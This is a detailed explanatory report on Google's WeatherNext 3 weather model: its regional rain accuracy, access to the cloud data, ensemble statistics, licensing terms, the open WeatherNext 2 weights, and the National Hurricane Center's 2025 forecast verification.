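This division of work limits what WeatherNext 3 can change for the public. Someone in Lagos who checks Search for rain this afternoon is probably reading a MetNet forecast, but WeatherNext 3 may matter a good deal for rain later in the week. Google's promise to consumers is about planning "a day or more ahead". The hourly runs help most with rain at short lead times, which MetNet already covers, so they may benefit Search users only modestly.

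### The claim about poorly served regions

Google says that rain forecasts will improve most in places where forecasts have historically been less reliable. It argues for the 5 km temperature grid on the grounds that Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region have had few detailed forecasts because regional models require expensive supercomputers.

WeatherNext 3 produces the same forecast grids for Malawi as for Germany, and Malawi doesn't need to buy a supercomputer to get them. Having the same grids doesn't mean the extra detail is equally accurate in both countries.

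There are good reasons to expect large gains in the tropics. Agrawal and colleagues found that HRES predicted rain much better in the United States than in the other regions they examined, which leaves more room for improvement elsewhere. Geostationary satellites orbit above the equator and observe Africa at least as well as Europe, so a model that uses their images directly should benefit.

The published tests of WeatherNext 3 don't establish how well it predicts rain in different regions. Rasp and colleagues report their main results as global averages. Their radar comparison covers only the contiguous United States, and they note that rain gauges, like weather stations, are very unevenly distributed. The IMERG precipitation dataset covers the whole world, but the model was trained on it, so it is not an independent check.

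For temperature, the team held back a random 5% of the land stations from training, and the model did almost as well at those stations as at the ones it was trained on. This is good evidence that it can fill in the gaps between stations. But a random sample of stations comes mostly from places with many stations, so the test is much less informative about a district in the Andes with none nearby.

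The best regional evidence in Google's research is for MetNet. Agrawal and colleagues found that it beat HRES in Africa, India and Brazil. Across the Global South as a whole, it was at least as accurate as HRES was in the Global North for most lead times and rainfall rates. They describe this as effectively eliminating the accuracy gap for certain conditions. However, this compares MetNet in the South with HRES, an older model, in the North, where users also have MetNet.

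In one case, a large thunderstorm system was developing over West Africa at noon UTC on 24 April 2024. The newest available HRES forecast, from 06 UTC, showed almost no sign of it. A Global MetNet forecast started at 11:58 UTC predicted the storm's position and strength well for the next seven hours.

For most of the regional scores, the team compared forecasts with data from the same radar satellite that supplied the training data, because there was too little ground radar. The model did well against ground radar in the United States, Europe and Japan, so it is unlikely to have merely learned the satellite's biases.

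These gains also came before WeatherNext 3. Search users in Africa had MetNet's rain forecasts almost a year and a half before the September announcement. In that announcement, Google promises a larger improvement but doesn't name any country where it measured one. Comparing forecasts for two or three days ahead with rain gauge readings in Ghana, Peru or Bangladesh would test the claim directly.

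## Forecast data on Google Cloud for researchers, developers and businesses

Researchers, developers and businesses can get WeatherNext 3's output from Google's Cloud Storage, BigQuery and Earth Engine, without the blending that Google does for Search and the Weather API. The data cover the whole globe, including Japan and the open ocean. They take more work to use than the API, which returns a town's forecast in a single request. One variable from one run can take up more than half a terabyte.

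### Getting access

Google grants access on request:

1. The applicant submits the WeatherNext Data Request form with the email address of a Google account. A personal Gmail address is enough. Google also accepts service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people, so a company can automate its downloads.
2. Google reviews requests as they arrive and typically approves them within 5 to 7 business days.
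3. Google adds the account to its allowlist. One approval opens all three services.
4. The user sets up the service they want. For BigQuery, this means subscribing to a listing that links the forecast tables to the user's own cloud project.

Applicants don't need a paid Google Cloud contract. Students and people who have never used Google Cloud can apply. Anyone Google had already approved for the older WeatherNext Graph or WeatherNext Gen data received access to WeatherNext 3 automatically, according to Google's *Model deprecation*.

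A week's wait for access hardly matters to a research project, but it is too long for anyone who signs up when a storm is already on its way.

### What each service holds

Only Cloud Storage has the 64 ensemble members and the upper-air data. BigQuery and Earth Engine have summaries of the surface variables, and Cloud Storage has the same summaries in a separate storage bucket.

| | Cloud Storage: members | Cloud Storage: summaries | BigQuery | Earth Engine |
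|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | All 64 members | Mean and five percentiles | Mean and five percentiles | Mean and five percentiles |
| Hourly surface variables, 10 km and 5 km | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upper air, 13 pressure levels | Main runs | No | No | No |
| Six-hour totals of rain and solar radiation | Main runs | No | No | No |
| Best suited to | Custom calculations, training other models | Python users who don't need members | Combining forecasts with business data | Maps and satellite images |

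The five percentiles are the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th. About a tenth of the members fall below the 10th percentile, and the 50th is the median. The 10 km data have 19 variables with six statistics each, or 114 values for every place and hour. The 5 km data have 12 values, six each for temperature and dew point.

Percentiles can serve as rough probabilities. In one of Google's examples, the user maps places where the 90th percentile of temperature is above 35 °C, meaning places with at least about a 10% chance of exceeding 35 °C. For most other thresholds, the percentiles give only a range of probabilities. If the 75th percentile of hourly rain is 0.4 mm and the 90th is 2 mm, the chance of more than 1 mm is between 10% and 25%. A user with the individual ensemble members can estimate that chance directly by counting how many exceed 1 mm.

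The summaries also contain almost no information about the six or so most extreme members, which lie above the 90th percentile. If two of the 64 members predict a disastrous downpour, a dam operator may well want to know about that 3% chance, but would need the individual members to see it.

**BigQuery** suits companies that already keep their data in tables. Each row covers one grid cell in one forecast run and contains all the forecast hours. A retailer can match the cells to a list of its stores and get a forecast for each store with one query.

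BigQuery bills by the amount of data a query reads, so careless queries can be expensive. Google warns that asking for a single row does not reduce the bill by itself, so users should also filter by initialization time and place. If Google stores the values as BigQuery's standard eight-byte decimals, a query for one statistic of one variable, covering the whole globe for one main run, reads about 19 GB, and a query for all 114 statistics reads about 2.1 TB.

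**Earth Engine** stores each forecast hour as an image with 114 layers, or 12 for the 5 km data. Users can combine these images with satellite pictures or land cover maps. According to Google's *WeatherNext forecasts on Earth Engine*, each image also includes the time it became available there. Users can subtract the initialization time from this to measure each forecast's actual delay instead of relying on Google's published targets.

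**Cloud Storage** receives each forecast first. The files are in Zarr, a format that divides large grids into compressed chunks, so a program can read only the chunks it needs. Google charges users for moving the members out of its us-east1 region, but not for running calculations on computers inside that region. It doesn't charge for transferring the summaries. After 28 days, Google moves the members to Nearline, a storage class that normally adds a fee for reading data.

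The member files also record each hour as a position within a six-hour step, and a user who overlooks this may extract only every sixth hour. The summary files have an ordinary hourly time axis.

### Why Google publishes summaries

Each surface variable on the 10 km grid has 1801 × 3600 points. For 64 members and 360 hours, a main run therefore produces

$$1801\times 3600\times 64\times 360\approx 149\ \text{billion values}$$

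At four bytes each, that is about 600 GB before compression. The summaries replace the 64 members with six statistics:

$$1801\times 3600\times 6\times 360\approx 14\ \text{billion values}$$

These take up about 56 GB, a little less than a tenth as much. The same arithmetic gives the size of the other parts of a main run:

| Uncompressed data from one main run | 64 members | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
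| One variable on the 10 km grid | 0.6 TB | 56 GB |
| One variable on the 5 km grid | 2.4 TB | 224 GB |
| All six upper-air variables on 13 levels, every six hours | 1.2 TB | Not published |

All the upper-atmosphere data take up about as much space as two surface variables, because they use a coarser grid and have 60 time steps instead of 360.

Google warns users that a global forecast with 64 members contains "hundreds of gigabytes". A single surface variable is that large without compression, and storing every member for that variable from each day's 24 runs would take about 4 TB.

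Few people need data for the whole globe. For a single grid cell, one variable from a main run has 64 × 360 = 23,040 values, which take up less than 100 kB. A program has to read somewhat more, since each chunk also contains neighboring cells or other hours, but a small company can still work with the members for its own sites.

### Why a wind farm needs the members

Suppose a wind farm sells its electricity by the day and wants to know how much it can safely promise. The operator could take the 10th percentile of output for each hour and add up the 24 values. This gives the wrong answer, as a case with four members and two hours shows:

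| Member | First hour (MWh) | Second hour (MWh) | Total (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 10 |

All four members predict a total of 10 MWh and differ only in timing, as they might when a band of strong wind could arrive an hour earlier or later. Yet the highest values for the two hours add up to 20 MWh, and the lowest add up to 0.

Adding percentiles across hours causes the same error. With the usual interpolation between members, the 10th percentile is 1.5 MWh in each hour and the 90th is 8.5 MWh. Adding them over the two hours gives a range of 3 to 17 MWh, although the forecast total is exactly 10 MWh. An operator that relied on the 3 MWh figure would promise less than a third of the electricity it could sell.

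Adding up hourly percentiles gives the correct percentiles for the day's total only if the members keep the same order every hour, so that the windiest member in one hour is the windiest in all of them. This rarely happens over a whole day, so the operator has to add up the hours within each member first and then take percentiles of the 64 totals. A company with several wind farms likewise has to add up the farms within each member before taking percentiles.

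Mean outputs can be added, so an average of 5 MWh in each of the two hours gives an average total of 10 MWh. But the mean wind speed doesn't give the mean output, because the power in wind rises with the cube of its speed. If one member predicts 5 m/s and another 15 m/s, the mean speed is 10 m/s, but the mean power in the wind is 75% higher than at a steady 10 m/s. Turbines stop gaining output once the wind is strong enough, so the difference in output depends on the turbine. The operator should convert wind speed to power for each member before averaging.

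Wind direction raises a similar problem because the data split wind into an eastward and a northward component. If half the members predict a strong west wind and half an equally strong east wind, the eastward component averages to zero, although every member predicts a windy day. Google also supplies wind speed as a separate variable, so users of the summaries can avoid this mistake.

### Faults in the members and the uses they harm

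The wind farm's calculation works only if each member follows a plausible course from hour to hour. This seems to hold for wind. Rasp and colleagues found no noticeable jumps in the hourly variables, including wind at 100 m, that the model learned from analyses.

The 5 km temperatures are worse, because each ensemble member's worldwide warm or cold offset changes every six hours. The model draws new random numbers at each step and does not feed the station head's output into the next step. The precipitation forecasts trained on PARDIG and IMERG also jump every six hours, though less clearly.

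The team partly fixed this by adding a score for the global average during training, which made members less likely to be too wet or too cloudy everywhere at once. The score worked well for precipitation and cloud cover, but it made the hexagonal patterns worse for the station head, so the team left it out there.

How much the faults matter depends on the calculation:

| Use of individual members | What goes wrong | Safer choice |
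|---|---|---|
| Counting hours of frost in the 5 km data | The temperature can cross zero because of a six-hourly jump | 10 km temperature members |
| Finding the day's highest temperature in the 5 km data | One block that is too warm can raise the maximum | 10 km temperature members |
| Mapping rain from a single storm | Hexagons distort the shape of the rain area, most of all in the PARDIG version | IMERG version, where they are weaker |
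| Feeding hourly rain into a model of a small stream | Hexagons and jumps can put rain in the wrong place or hour | Totals over a larger area and several hours |

The 10 km temperatures avoid the jumps but match thermometers less closely, so a user gives up some accuracy for a realistic sequence.

Adding up 5 km temperatures over a country causes a less obvious error. In a real forecast, some cities turn out warmer than expected and others colder, so the differences partly cancel. If a member is too cold everywhere, they don't cancel, and the members will probably overstate the uncertainty in national heating demand for a given evening. Over a whole week, the members may instead understate the chance that it stays cold throughout, because the offset keeps changing and each member's warm and cold periods tend to cancel.

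Rain totals over larger areas are more reliable. Rasp and colleagues compared the PARDIG version's six-hour rainfall with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using averages and maxima over areas of increasing size. They found no systematic loss of skill as the areas grew, even though the version's ensemble members contain hexagons. Google mentions flood forecasting as one use that benefits. But the team left extreme rainfall for future work, so the result is encouraging for ordinary wet weather and weaker evidence about the most damaging floods.

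People who use BigQuery or Earth Engine don't work with individual ensemble members, so their main concern is the hexagons in the PARDIG version's mean. The hexagons are less visible in the median, but if 40% of the members predict rain, the median is zero and the map looks dry. Users who want to show where it might rain can also look at the 75th or 90th percentile.

### The archive

An archive of past forecasts lets a business check how well WeatherNext 3 would have served it before it relies on the model. Google's archive begins in 2024, with fewer runs in the first two years:

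| Forecasts from | Runs per day | Starting times (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | 8 | 00, 06, 12 and 18 for 15 days; 03, 09, 15 and 21 for 48 hours |
| 2026 onward | 24 | 00, 06, 12 and 18 for 15 days; all other hours for 48 hours |

At launch, only the 2026 data were ready. In September, Google still marked 2024 and 2025 as "currently being backfilled" and described their interim runs as hourly. By early December, it had removed that label from its Cloud Storage guide and listed interim runs only every six hours for those years, halfway between the main runs. The data for both years therefore seem complete or nearly complete, although Google has not announced that the backfill is finished. Anyone who wants to test the benefit of hourly updates can use only the 2026 forecasts.

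Some forecasts in the archive may look more accurate than they could have been at the time. The production model's training data run to 30 June 2026, so if Google used it to produce forecasts for earlier dates, it had already been trained on the weather it was predicting.

Google could have produced each year's forecasts in the archive with a version of the model not trained on that year's data, because Rasp and colleagues trained separate versions with data ending at the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026. But Google's data guides don't specify which version produced which part of the archive. A trader testing a strategy should ask Google which version was used, or use only forecasts from July 2026 onward.

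Those later forecasts are also the best guide to the data users now receive. Google cautions in its Earth Engine catalog that the operational model's accuracy may not correspond directly to that reported for the research model.

### Moving from older WeatherNext data

Google retired the WeatherNext Gen and WeatherNext Graph data sets about a month before it released the WeatherNext 3 data. Anyone who depended on the older data for daily work had to switch to WeatherNext 2 in the meantime, and perhaps switch again in September.

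WeatherNext 2 data remain available, but Google recommends switching to WeatherNext 3. It warns that WeatherNext 2 may have become less accurate after ECMWF upgraded its forecasting system in May, because the older model had not been trained on data from the new system. Switching requires some code changes because Google renamed several variables. For example, *2m_temperature* became *temperature_2m*, and code that uses the old name will fail.

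Google offers data sets containing only the ensemble mean for users who prefer a single forecast, like the one WeatherNext Graph produced. It introduced them for WeatherNext 2 in May 2026, with an archive going back to 2022, and now offers them for WeatherNext 3 too. The mean is convenient as a single forecast of temperature, but it can mislead for rain. If the ensemble members place a narrow band of heavy showers in different valleys, the mean shows light rain in all those valleys, which no member predicted.

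### PARDIG and SatWeave

To judge an archived forecast, a user also needs to know what weather occurred, which is especially difficult for rain. *PARDIG* (Shalev, Rasp and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 13.4% of the world's land has enough rain gauges to meet the World Meteorological Organization's requirements for monitoring annual precipitation.

In November 2026, Google released PARDIG, its own precipitation estimate, as an open data set. It comes in two versions:

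- The **near-real-time version** starts in 2016 and continues to the present. It has a 10 km grid with a value every 15 minutes, and Google delivers it 2 to 8 hours after the time it describes.
- The **long record** goes back to 1999. It relies on older satellite archives and ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, because Google's satellite mosaic doesn't reach back that far.

The AI model PARDIG was trained on data from a radar satellite that measures rain only along a strip about 245 km wide. For each estimate, PARDIG uses satellite images and ECMWF data from the surrounding four hours. The near-real-time version uses images taken up to 90 minutes after the hour being estimated, so it can't be available immediately.

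The model first assigns probabilities to 14 ranges of rainfall intensity. Converting these into a single amount can give dry results too often, as taking the median of an ensemble does. Shalev and colleagues therefore chose lower probability thresholds so that light and heavy rain appear about as often in PARDIG as in the satellite radar's measurements.

The team trained PARDIG without ground radar or rain gauges so that both could be used for testing. The results confirm the preliminary finding that PARDIG is more accurate than IMERG. It came closer to radar measurements in the United States, Europe and Japan, and to readings from 36,678 weather stations. It was also more accurate than ECMWF's short forecasts and two other widely used rainfall records. The largest improvements were in extreme rain, where a better record is most useful to flood researchers.

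This is strong evidence because the instruments are independent and the result holds on three continents. Most of the comparison covers years the model trained on, but the team extended the American and Japanese tests to 2025. The result is less certain near the poles because the radar satellite takes no measurements beyond about 67° north or south.

PARDIG is a poor benchmark for WeatherNext 3, which was trained to reproduce it. Rain gauges or ground radar give a fairer test where they exist. PARDIG is better suited to comparing other forecasts, or to estimating how much rain has fallen in a river basin without gauges.

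SatWeave, which Google released with PARDIG, is an hourly mosaic of images from five geostationary satellites. Google DeepMind provides both an archive and live data. Each of SatWeave's 17 channels covers a different band of light, and WeatherNext 3 and the near-real-time version of PARDIG use 11 of them. Other developers can now train a model on the same kind of images without first combining the satellites' data themselves.

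## Who may use the forecasts and the model, and on what terms

Outsiders can get WeatherNext 3's forecasts but not the model that makes them. Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather*, the front page of its developer site, presents three options: ready-made forecast data, running a model on demand on Google's cloud, and downloading a model's weights. The weights are the numbers a neural network learned in training, and with them anyone can run the model on their own computers. Google sets different terms for each option, and its documentation offers WeatherNext 3 only as data:

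| | WeatherNext 3 | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast data | On request | On request |
| Running the model on Google Cloud | No documented service | On request, for customers with a billing account |
| Weights | None as of 28 November 2026 | Free to download since 6 August 2026 |

### Two licences for one forecast

The licence for forecast data depends on the time the data describes. Google applies its experimental terms to values for the future and for the past hour. Once the time a value describes is more than an hour in the past, the value automatically comes under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material if they credit the source.

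Most forecasts therefore contain some values under CC BY and others under the experimental terms. For example, the 09 UTC interim run should reach Cloud Storage at 16:10 UTC with 48 hourly values for each place. The six values for 10 to 15 UTC are CC BY on arrival because they describe times more than an hour ago. The other 42 become CC BY one at a time, starting with the 16 UTC value at 17 UTC. The last value of a main run stays under the experimental terms until 15 days and one hour after initialization.

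A forecast value becomes free to share only after the time it predicts has passed, so nobody can avoid the experimental terms by waiting and still have a usable forecast. The open licence mainly helps researchers, who can publish past forecasts alongside a paper, train their own models on them, or give copies to colleagues who never filled in Google's request form.

The boundary used to be 48 hours. Google still gave that figure in its guide to the WeatherNext 2 data on 1 September 2026, the day after WeatherNext 3 launched, but its terms page had the one-hour rule by 5 September. The older guide also counted from when Google generated a forecast, not from the time the forecast describes. On that reading, a prediction for ten days ahead would have become free to share after two days, which the new wording rules out.

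### The experimental terms as of June 2025

The full text of the experimental terms, Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025), dates from 3 June 2025, 15 months before the WeatherNext 3 announcement. Its 48-hour boundary no longer matches Google's pages, so other clauses may also be out of date. Anyone planning a product should check the current version with Google.

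Under the June 2025 terms, users could do almost anything with the data inside their own organization, including make money from them. They could also share the data with contractors and with subsidiaries in which they held a majority of votes. Google placed much tighter limits on what users could offer to the public, but it allowed a "Value Added Service", meaning something derived from the data for a specific purpose that the data alone could not serve. Changing the color, format or map projection, selecting places or hours, or applying a fixed percentage adjustment did not qualify, and Google still considered data altered only in these ways to be raw.

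These examples apply the June 2025 rules to a forecast for tomorrow:

| Use | Position under the June 2025 text |
|---|---|
| A supermarket chain decides how much ice cream to send to each store | Allowed as internal use |
| A lecturer gives the data to named students, who may not pass them on | Allowed for education |
| A farm adviser combines the forecast with soil data and publishes advice on when to irrigate | Allowed if readers can't easily recover the forecast from the advice |
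| A consultancy predicts the output of its clients' wind turbines | Allowed, but possibly only for known clients and their internal use |
| A website publishes a colored map of tomorrow's temperatures in France | Forbidden, because the map still counts as raw data |
| A company passes the values on through its own API | Forbidden |

The wind consultancy has to be careful because clients may be able to work out the forecast wind speed from the predicted power output. Manufacturers often publish how much power a turbine produces at each wind speed, so a client can do this unless the turbine is standing still or running at full power. Google restricted services that make this easy. Clients could not pass the predictions on or build their own services from them.

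On a plain reading, these rules also prevented outsiders from building an ordinary weather app from the free data, because a value such as "18 °C in Lyon at noon tomorrow" is a selection from the raw forecast. A developer who wants to show such values to the public needs separate permission or a different source, such as Google's paid Weather API.

The June 2025 terms also covered Weather Lab, Google's public website that maps its forecasts. Google listed social media among the ways of sharing raw data, so the terms, read literally, prohibited posting a screenshot of tomorrow's forecast map there. Under the current one-hour rule, anyone could post a map of the forecast for noon once it is 1 p.m.

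Anyone sharing raw data or an easily reversible service had to include a copy of the terms and a copyright notice, and describe any changes. The farm adviser, who shares neither, still had to credit Google and add a notice that the data were "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use".

**Excluded countries.** In June 2025 Google excluded residents of Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, as well as of Crimea and the self-declared republics of Donetsk and Luhansk. It also barred everyone else from offering derived services in those places. The restrictions depended on the user's location, not the area being forecast, so a shipping company in Singapore could look up the wind off Jakarta but could not offer customers in Jakarta a routing service based on the forecasts.

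Google did not explain its choice of countries. If Indonesia is still excluded, that fits poorly with Google's promotion of the 5 km grid for the Asia-Pacific region. CC BY 4.0 does not exclude any countries, so researchers in Indonesia should be able to use the older data if they can get a copy.

In June 2025, the data were free apart from cloud charges, but Google reserved the right to introduce "reasonable fees" with at least a month's written notice. It limited its total liability to $500, even for losses caused by a faulty forecast file or its own negligence, unless local law gave the user stronger rights. If someone sued Google over an organization's derived service, the organization had to cover Google's costs, except where Google was at fault.

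**Changes and termination.** Under the June 2025 terms, Google could change most provisions 14 days after posting the new version, and could change or withdraw the data at its discretion. Users who rejected new terms or a new fee had to stop using the data, but could keep running derived services on forecasts they already had. This exception is little help to a business that issues daily forecasts, because its last forecast runs out after 15 days. Users whose access Google ended for breaking the terms had to delete the data and any services built from it, and tell their customers to stop using those services. They could not apply again.

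Google invited users to ask permission for other purposes, and at least one company, the weather data service Open-Meteo, makes the individual forecasts available to the public. Its *Google WeatherNext 2 API* offers all 64 members of the older model for up to 15 days ahead. Open-Meteo calculates extra variables such as cloud cover and fills in hourly values, but users can also request the original six-hour steps. This looks like the kind of access that the June 2025 terms forbade without special permission. Open-Meteo doesn't say on that page what permission it has, and a separate agreement with Google is quite possible.

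### Running WeatherNext 2 on Google Cloud

Ready-made data cover only Google's own runs, so a customer who wants to change the starting conditions has to run a model. Google offers this as managed inference, where the customer sets up the forecast and Google's cloud runs it. Google introduced the service, which uses WeatherNext 2, on 3 October 2025, according to its release notes.

According to Google's *Accessing WeatherNext on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the customer chooses three things:

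- **The size of the ensemble.** An insurer worried about rare floods could ask for far more than 64 members.
- **The length of the forecast.** A port that needs only the next two days doesn't have to pay for computing all 15.
- **The starting conditions.** A company can add its own observations, test a hypothetical situation, or start from the main US global model's data instead of ECMWF's.

Google fine-tuned the released version of WeatherNext 2 to start from ECMWF's operational analysis, according to a model page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Starting the model from American data may therefore reduce its accuracy.

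Approval for the forecast data doesn't include this service. Google has to add the customer's cloud project to a separate allowlist, and the project needs a billing account. The customer must also request a quota of Nvidia A100 or H100 chips, because the default quota is zero.

Google forbids customers, and the people who use their products, to develop "a similar or competing product or service" with the model or its forecasts. They also may not reverse engineer the model or use the forecasts to train similar models, except in fine-tuning that Google has authorized. A shipping company can probably use custom forecasts to plan its routes under these terms. It is less clear whether a start-up can use them to sell global weather forecasts, since Google sells those too.

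The ban appears to cover only forecasts from models run on Google Cloud. Google lists it under managed inference, and CC BY 4.0 contains no such ban. A rival could therefore train a model on WeatherNext 3's past forecasts from the public archive, but not on forecasts it paid to generate with WeatherNext 2.

### The models anyone can download

The same start-up has a simpler way around the ban, which is to download WeatherNext 2 and run it elsewhere. Google released the code and weights on 6 August 2026, four weeks before it announced WeatherNext 3. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced the release alongside a study in *Nature* on cyclone forecasts, and named operational forecasting among the intended uses. The release contains three kinds of model:

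| Model | Grid | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | About 28 km | Global weather and cyclones, including wind at 100 m |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | About 28 km | The version that ran during the 2025 hurricane season, without wind at 100 m |
| WeatherNext 2-mini | About 111 km | Experiments and teaching on modest hardware |

Google's pages are inconsistent about which versions of WeatherNext 2 it has released. The release notes and support page mention only the mini version, but the list of open models also includes the full-size model. The Hugging Face page offers a converted copy of the full-size weights, which confirms that they were released. These weights consist of four separately trained networks. Each version of the model has 183.8 million parameters, while many large language models have hundreds of billions.

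The code has an Apache 2.0 licence and the weights are CC BY 4.0. Both allow commercial use, and neither bans competing products. *Google DeepMind open sources WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones*, a news item from the AI consultancy DataNorth AI, reports that the original weights of Google's earlier weather models GraphCast and GenCast were for non-commercial use only. Google now lists those two under the same open licences as WeatherNext 2.

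A national weather service can therefore run WeatherNext 2 without asking Google and adapt it to its own region. Each ensemble member takes just under a minute on one of Google's TPU chips, so 1,000 members would take up to 17 hours on one chip, or about ten minutes on a hundred. The mini version needs much less computing power. It runs on one TPU in a free online notebook, and according to Hugging Face a small graphics card or even an ordinary processor is enough.

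### What outsiders can and cannot reproduce

Google's list of open models did not include WeatherNext 3 on 28 November 2026, almost three months after Google announced the model, and Google has not given a date for releasing the weights. In early August, Google invited visitors on its developer site to run an earlier model on their own hardware and reproduce its published results, but that offer doesn't cover WeatherNext 3.

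With WeatherNext 2, an outsider can run the model on an old ECMWF analysis and check whether the new forecasts score as well as Google reported. Individual ensemble members won't match Google's because the random numbers differ. The statistics should match, though perhaps not exactly, because the public and operational versions may have been trained on data through different years. The weights on Hugging Face were trained on data through 2024. Rasp and colleagues give the cutoff for Google's operational version as the end of 2024 in one passage and the end of 2025 in another.

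Outsiders can examine only the finished forecasts from WeatherNext 3. Anyone with access can check the forecasts' accuracy against thermometers and rain gauges, but the forecasts alone don't show why they are accurate or inaccurate. To learn how much the satellite images contribute, for example, someone would have to run or retrain the model without them, and only Google can do that with the original model. Rasp and colleagues also don't explain the model's weak results for forecasts six hours ahead.

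Outsiders also can't use the station head to predict the temperature at an exact point and moment, because Google publishes its output only for whole hours on the 5 km grid. With the weights, they could make a forecast for a village in a narrow valley at the village's own elevation. The benefit might be small, because accuracy hardly changed when Rasp and colleagues made predictions for the exact positions of weather stations.

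A well-funded laboratory could try to build a similar model. Rasp and colleagues describe the design and the stages of training in detail. The team trains the network on a coarse grid, then on two finer ones, and finally trains the station head while keeping the rest fixed. Much of the training data is public, including SatWeave and PARDIG. Building such a model would test whether the method works, but its errors would differ from those of WeatherNext 3.

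### Experimental forecasts in everyday products

Google describes WeatherNext as an experimental system under active research and provides its forecasts "as-is". They are not official forecasts or warnings. Where life and property are at risk, Google tells users on its terms page to "never rely on WeatherNext as a sole source of information" and to follow their national weather service and local emergency authorities. The disclaimer also applies to old data. According to Google's Earth Engine catalog, researchers who publish findings from the CC BY archive must repeat the disclaimer's sentence about real-world use.

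Yet Google is putting the same model into Search, Gemini and Maps, which are made for real-world use. Its September announcement named emergency responders and air traffic controllers among the people better forecasts could help, then ended with a disclaimer referring readers to official agencies. The June 2025 data terms went further and described the data as "not intended for consumer use".

Two differences explain part of the contradiction. First, the data terms govern what outsiders do with the raw forecasts, while Search users see a blend that Google has processed further. Second, forecasts and warnings serve different purposes. A family can't tell from a forecast of 80 mm of rain whether the river will flood their street or whether they should leave. The authorities who issue warnings know the local dangers and are responsible for the decision. In Google's Weather API, alerts have had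 their own generally available service, separate from forecasts, since November 2025.

The word "experimental" is harder to defend, because the model helps supply one of the world's most widely used weather forecasts. The word made sense when it described a research data set with a few hundred specialist users. It also protects Google legally, and together with the $500 limit it leaves nearly all the risk with companies that use the data.

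The advice to follow official warnings is sound however accurate the model becomes. If Search shows light rain while the local weather service warns of a flash flood, people should act on the warning. Few of them will have read a disclaimer on a developer site or at the foot of a blog post, so the advice matters most where Google shows the forecast.

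## Weather agencies and outside partners

The National Hurricane Center (NHC), the US agency that forecasts tropical cyclones in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, has used Google's AI forecasts since 2025, starting with a predecessor of WeatherNext 3. Neither the WeatherNext 3 paper nor Google DeepMind's product page names an agency or company that has adopted the new model.

In their paper, Rasp and colleagues thank experts at NHC, "UKMet" and "WNI". The last two are presumably the UK's Met Office and Weathernews, which works with Google on short-range rain forecasts in Japan. The paper doesn't describe what these experts contributed. They may have tested the forecasts or only given advice, and neither would mean that their employers use the model.

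The documented cases involve other Google models, or leave the version open:

| Organization | What it has done | Google model |
|---|---|---|
| NHC | Uses Google's cyclone forecasts as guidance | Earlier cyclone model in 2025, version not stated for 2026 |
| Met Office | Contributed to Google's cyclone study | Earlier cyclone model |
| Weathernews | Provides short-range rain forecasts in Japan | Nowcasting technology developed with Google |
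| Open-Meteo | Passes forecasts on to the public | WeatherNext 2 |
| Carrier, a heating and cooling company | Chose the forecasts for a home energy system | WeatherNext Gen and Graph |

### How Google's forecasts reached the hurricane center

In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers Ferran Alet and Tom Andersson visited the National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami (Meares, 2025, *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*). Google's engineers developed their hurricane model in close contact with scientists at NHC and at Colorado State University's Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA) (Michigan Public, 2025). In June, Google opened Weather Lab, a website where visitors can compare its experimental cyclone forecasts with those of conventional models.

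In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes 2025 as a season of experimentation. NHC and its partners tested the AI models before anyone relied on them. Forecasters began using the models as guidance during the season, as they gained experience. An experimental version of their display software showed Google's ensemble next to an AI ensemble from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), NHC's parent agency.

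The 2025 season was the first in which the National Hurricane Center used AI models in real-time operations, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the center's review of that year's forecasts. Forecasts from some of the models did not always arrive in time.

Physics-based global models have the same problem. NHC issues a forecast every six hours and gives itself three hours to prepare it, so the 12 UTC forecast goes out at 15 UTC. The main US global model finishes its 12 UTC run at about 16 UTC, an hour too late. Forecasters therefore work with an adjusted version of the previous run:

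1. They take the run from 06 UTC and look up the position and strength it predicted for the storm at 12 UTC.
2. They compare that prediction with the storm's observed position and strength at 12 UTC.
3. They smooth the rest of the forecast and shift it so that it starts from the observed values.

If the storm is 20 km north of where the model placed it, the predicted track moves north as well. NHC's records list Google's forecast as GDMI, which is the mean of Google's ensemble after this adjustment.

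WeatherNext 3 would need the same treatment. If its cyclone predictions are released on the same schedule as its other data, the 06 UTC run would arrive at about 13:45 UTC, in time for the 15 UTC forecast.

### The 2025 season in figures

After each season, NHC specialists reconstruct where every storm was and how strong it was, and the center scores all forecasts against that record. Cangialosi and colleagues compare Google's model with the official forecast on exactly the same set of cases. The average errors in the storm's position, in nautical miles (1.85 km), were:

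| Lead time | Atlantic, NHC | Atlantic, Google | Eastern Pacific, NHC | Eastern Pacific, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, Google's errors were 15 to 18% smaller than NHC's from one to three days ahead, and about the same at four and five days. In the eastern Pacific, Google had no advantage one day ahead but a large one later, with errors 27% smaller at four days, even though NHC's own forecasts there set accuracy records from one to five days ahead.

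The report's summary describes Google's performance in the Atlantic as only slightly better. It looks that way on the skill score that NHC prefers, which compares a forecast's error, *e*<sub>f</sub>, with the error of a simple baseline, *e*<sub>b</sub>:

$$\text{skill}=100\times\frac{e_b-e_f}{e_b}$$

The baseline uses only the storm's recent movement and how storms usually behave. Its error three days ahead was 293.5 nautical miles. Relative to that error, NHC has a skill of 72% and Google 77%, which means that Google's error was almost a fifth smaller than NHC's.

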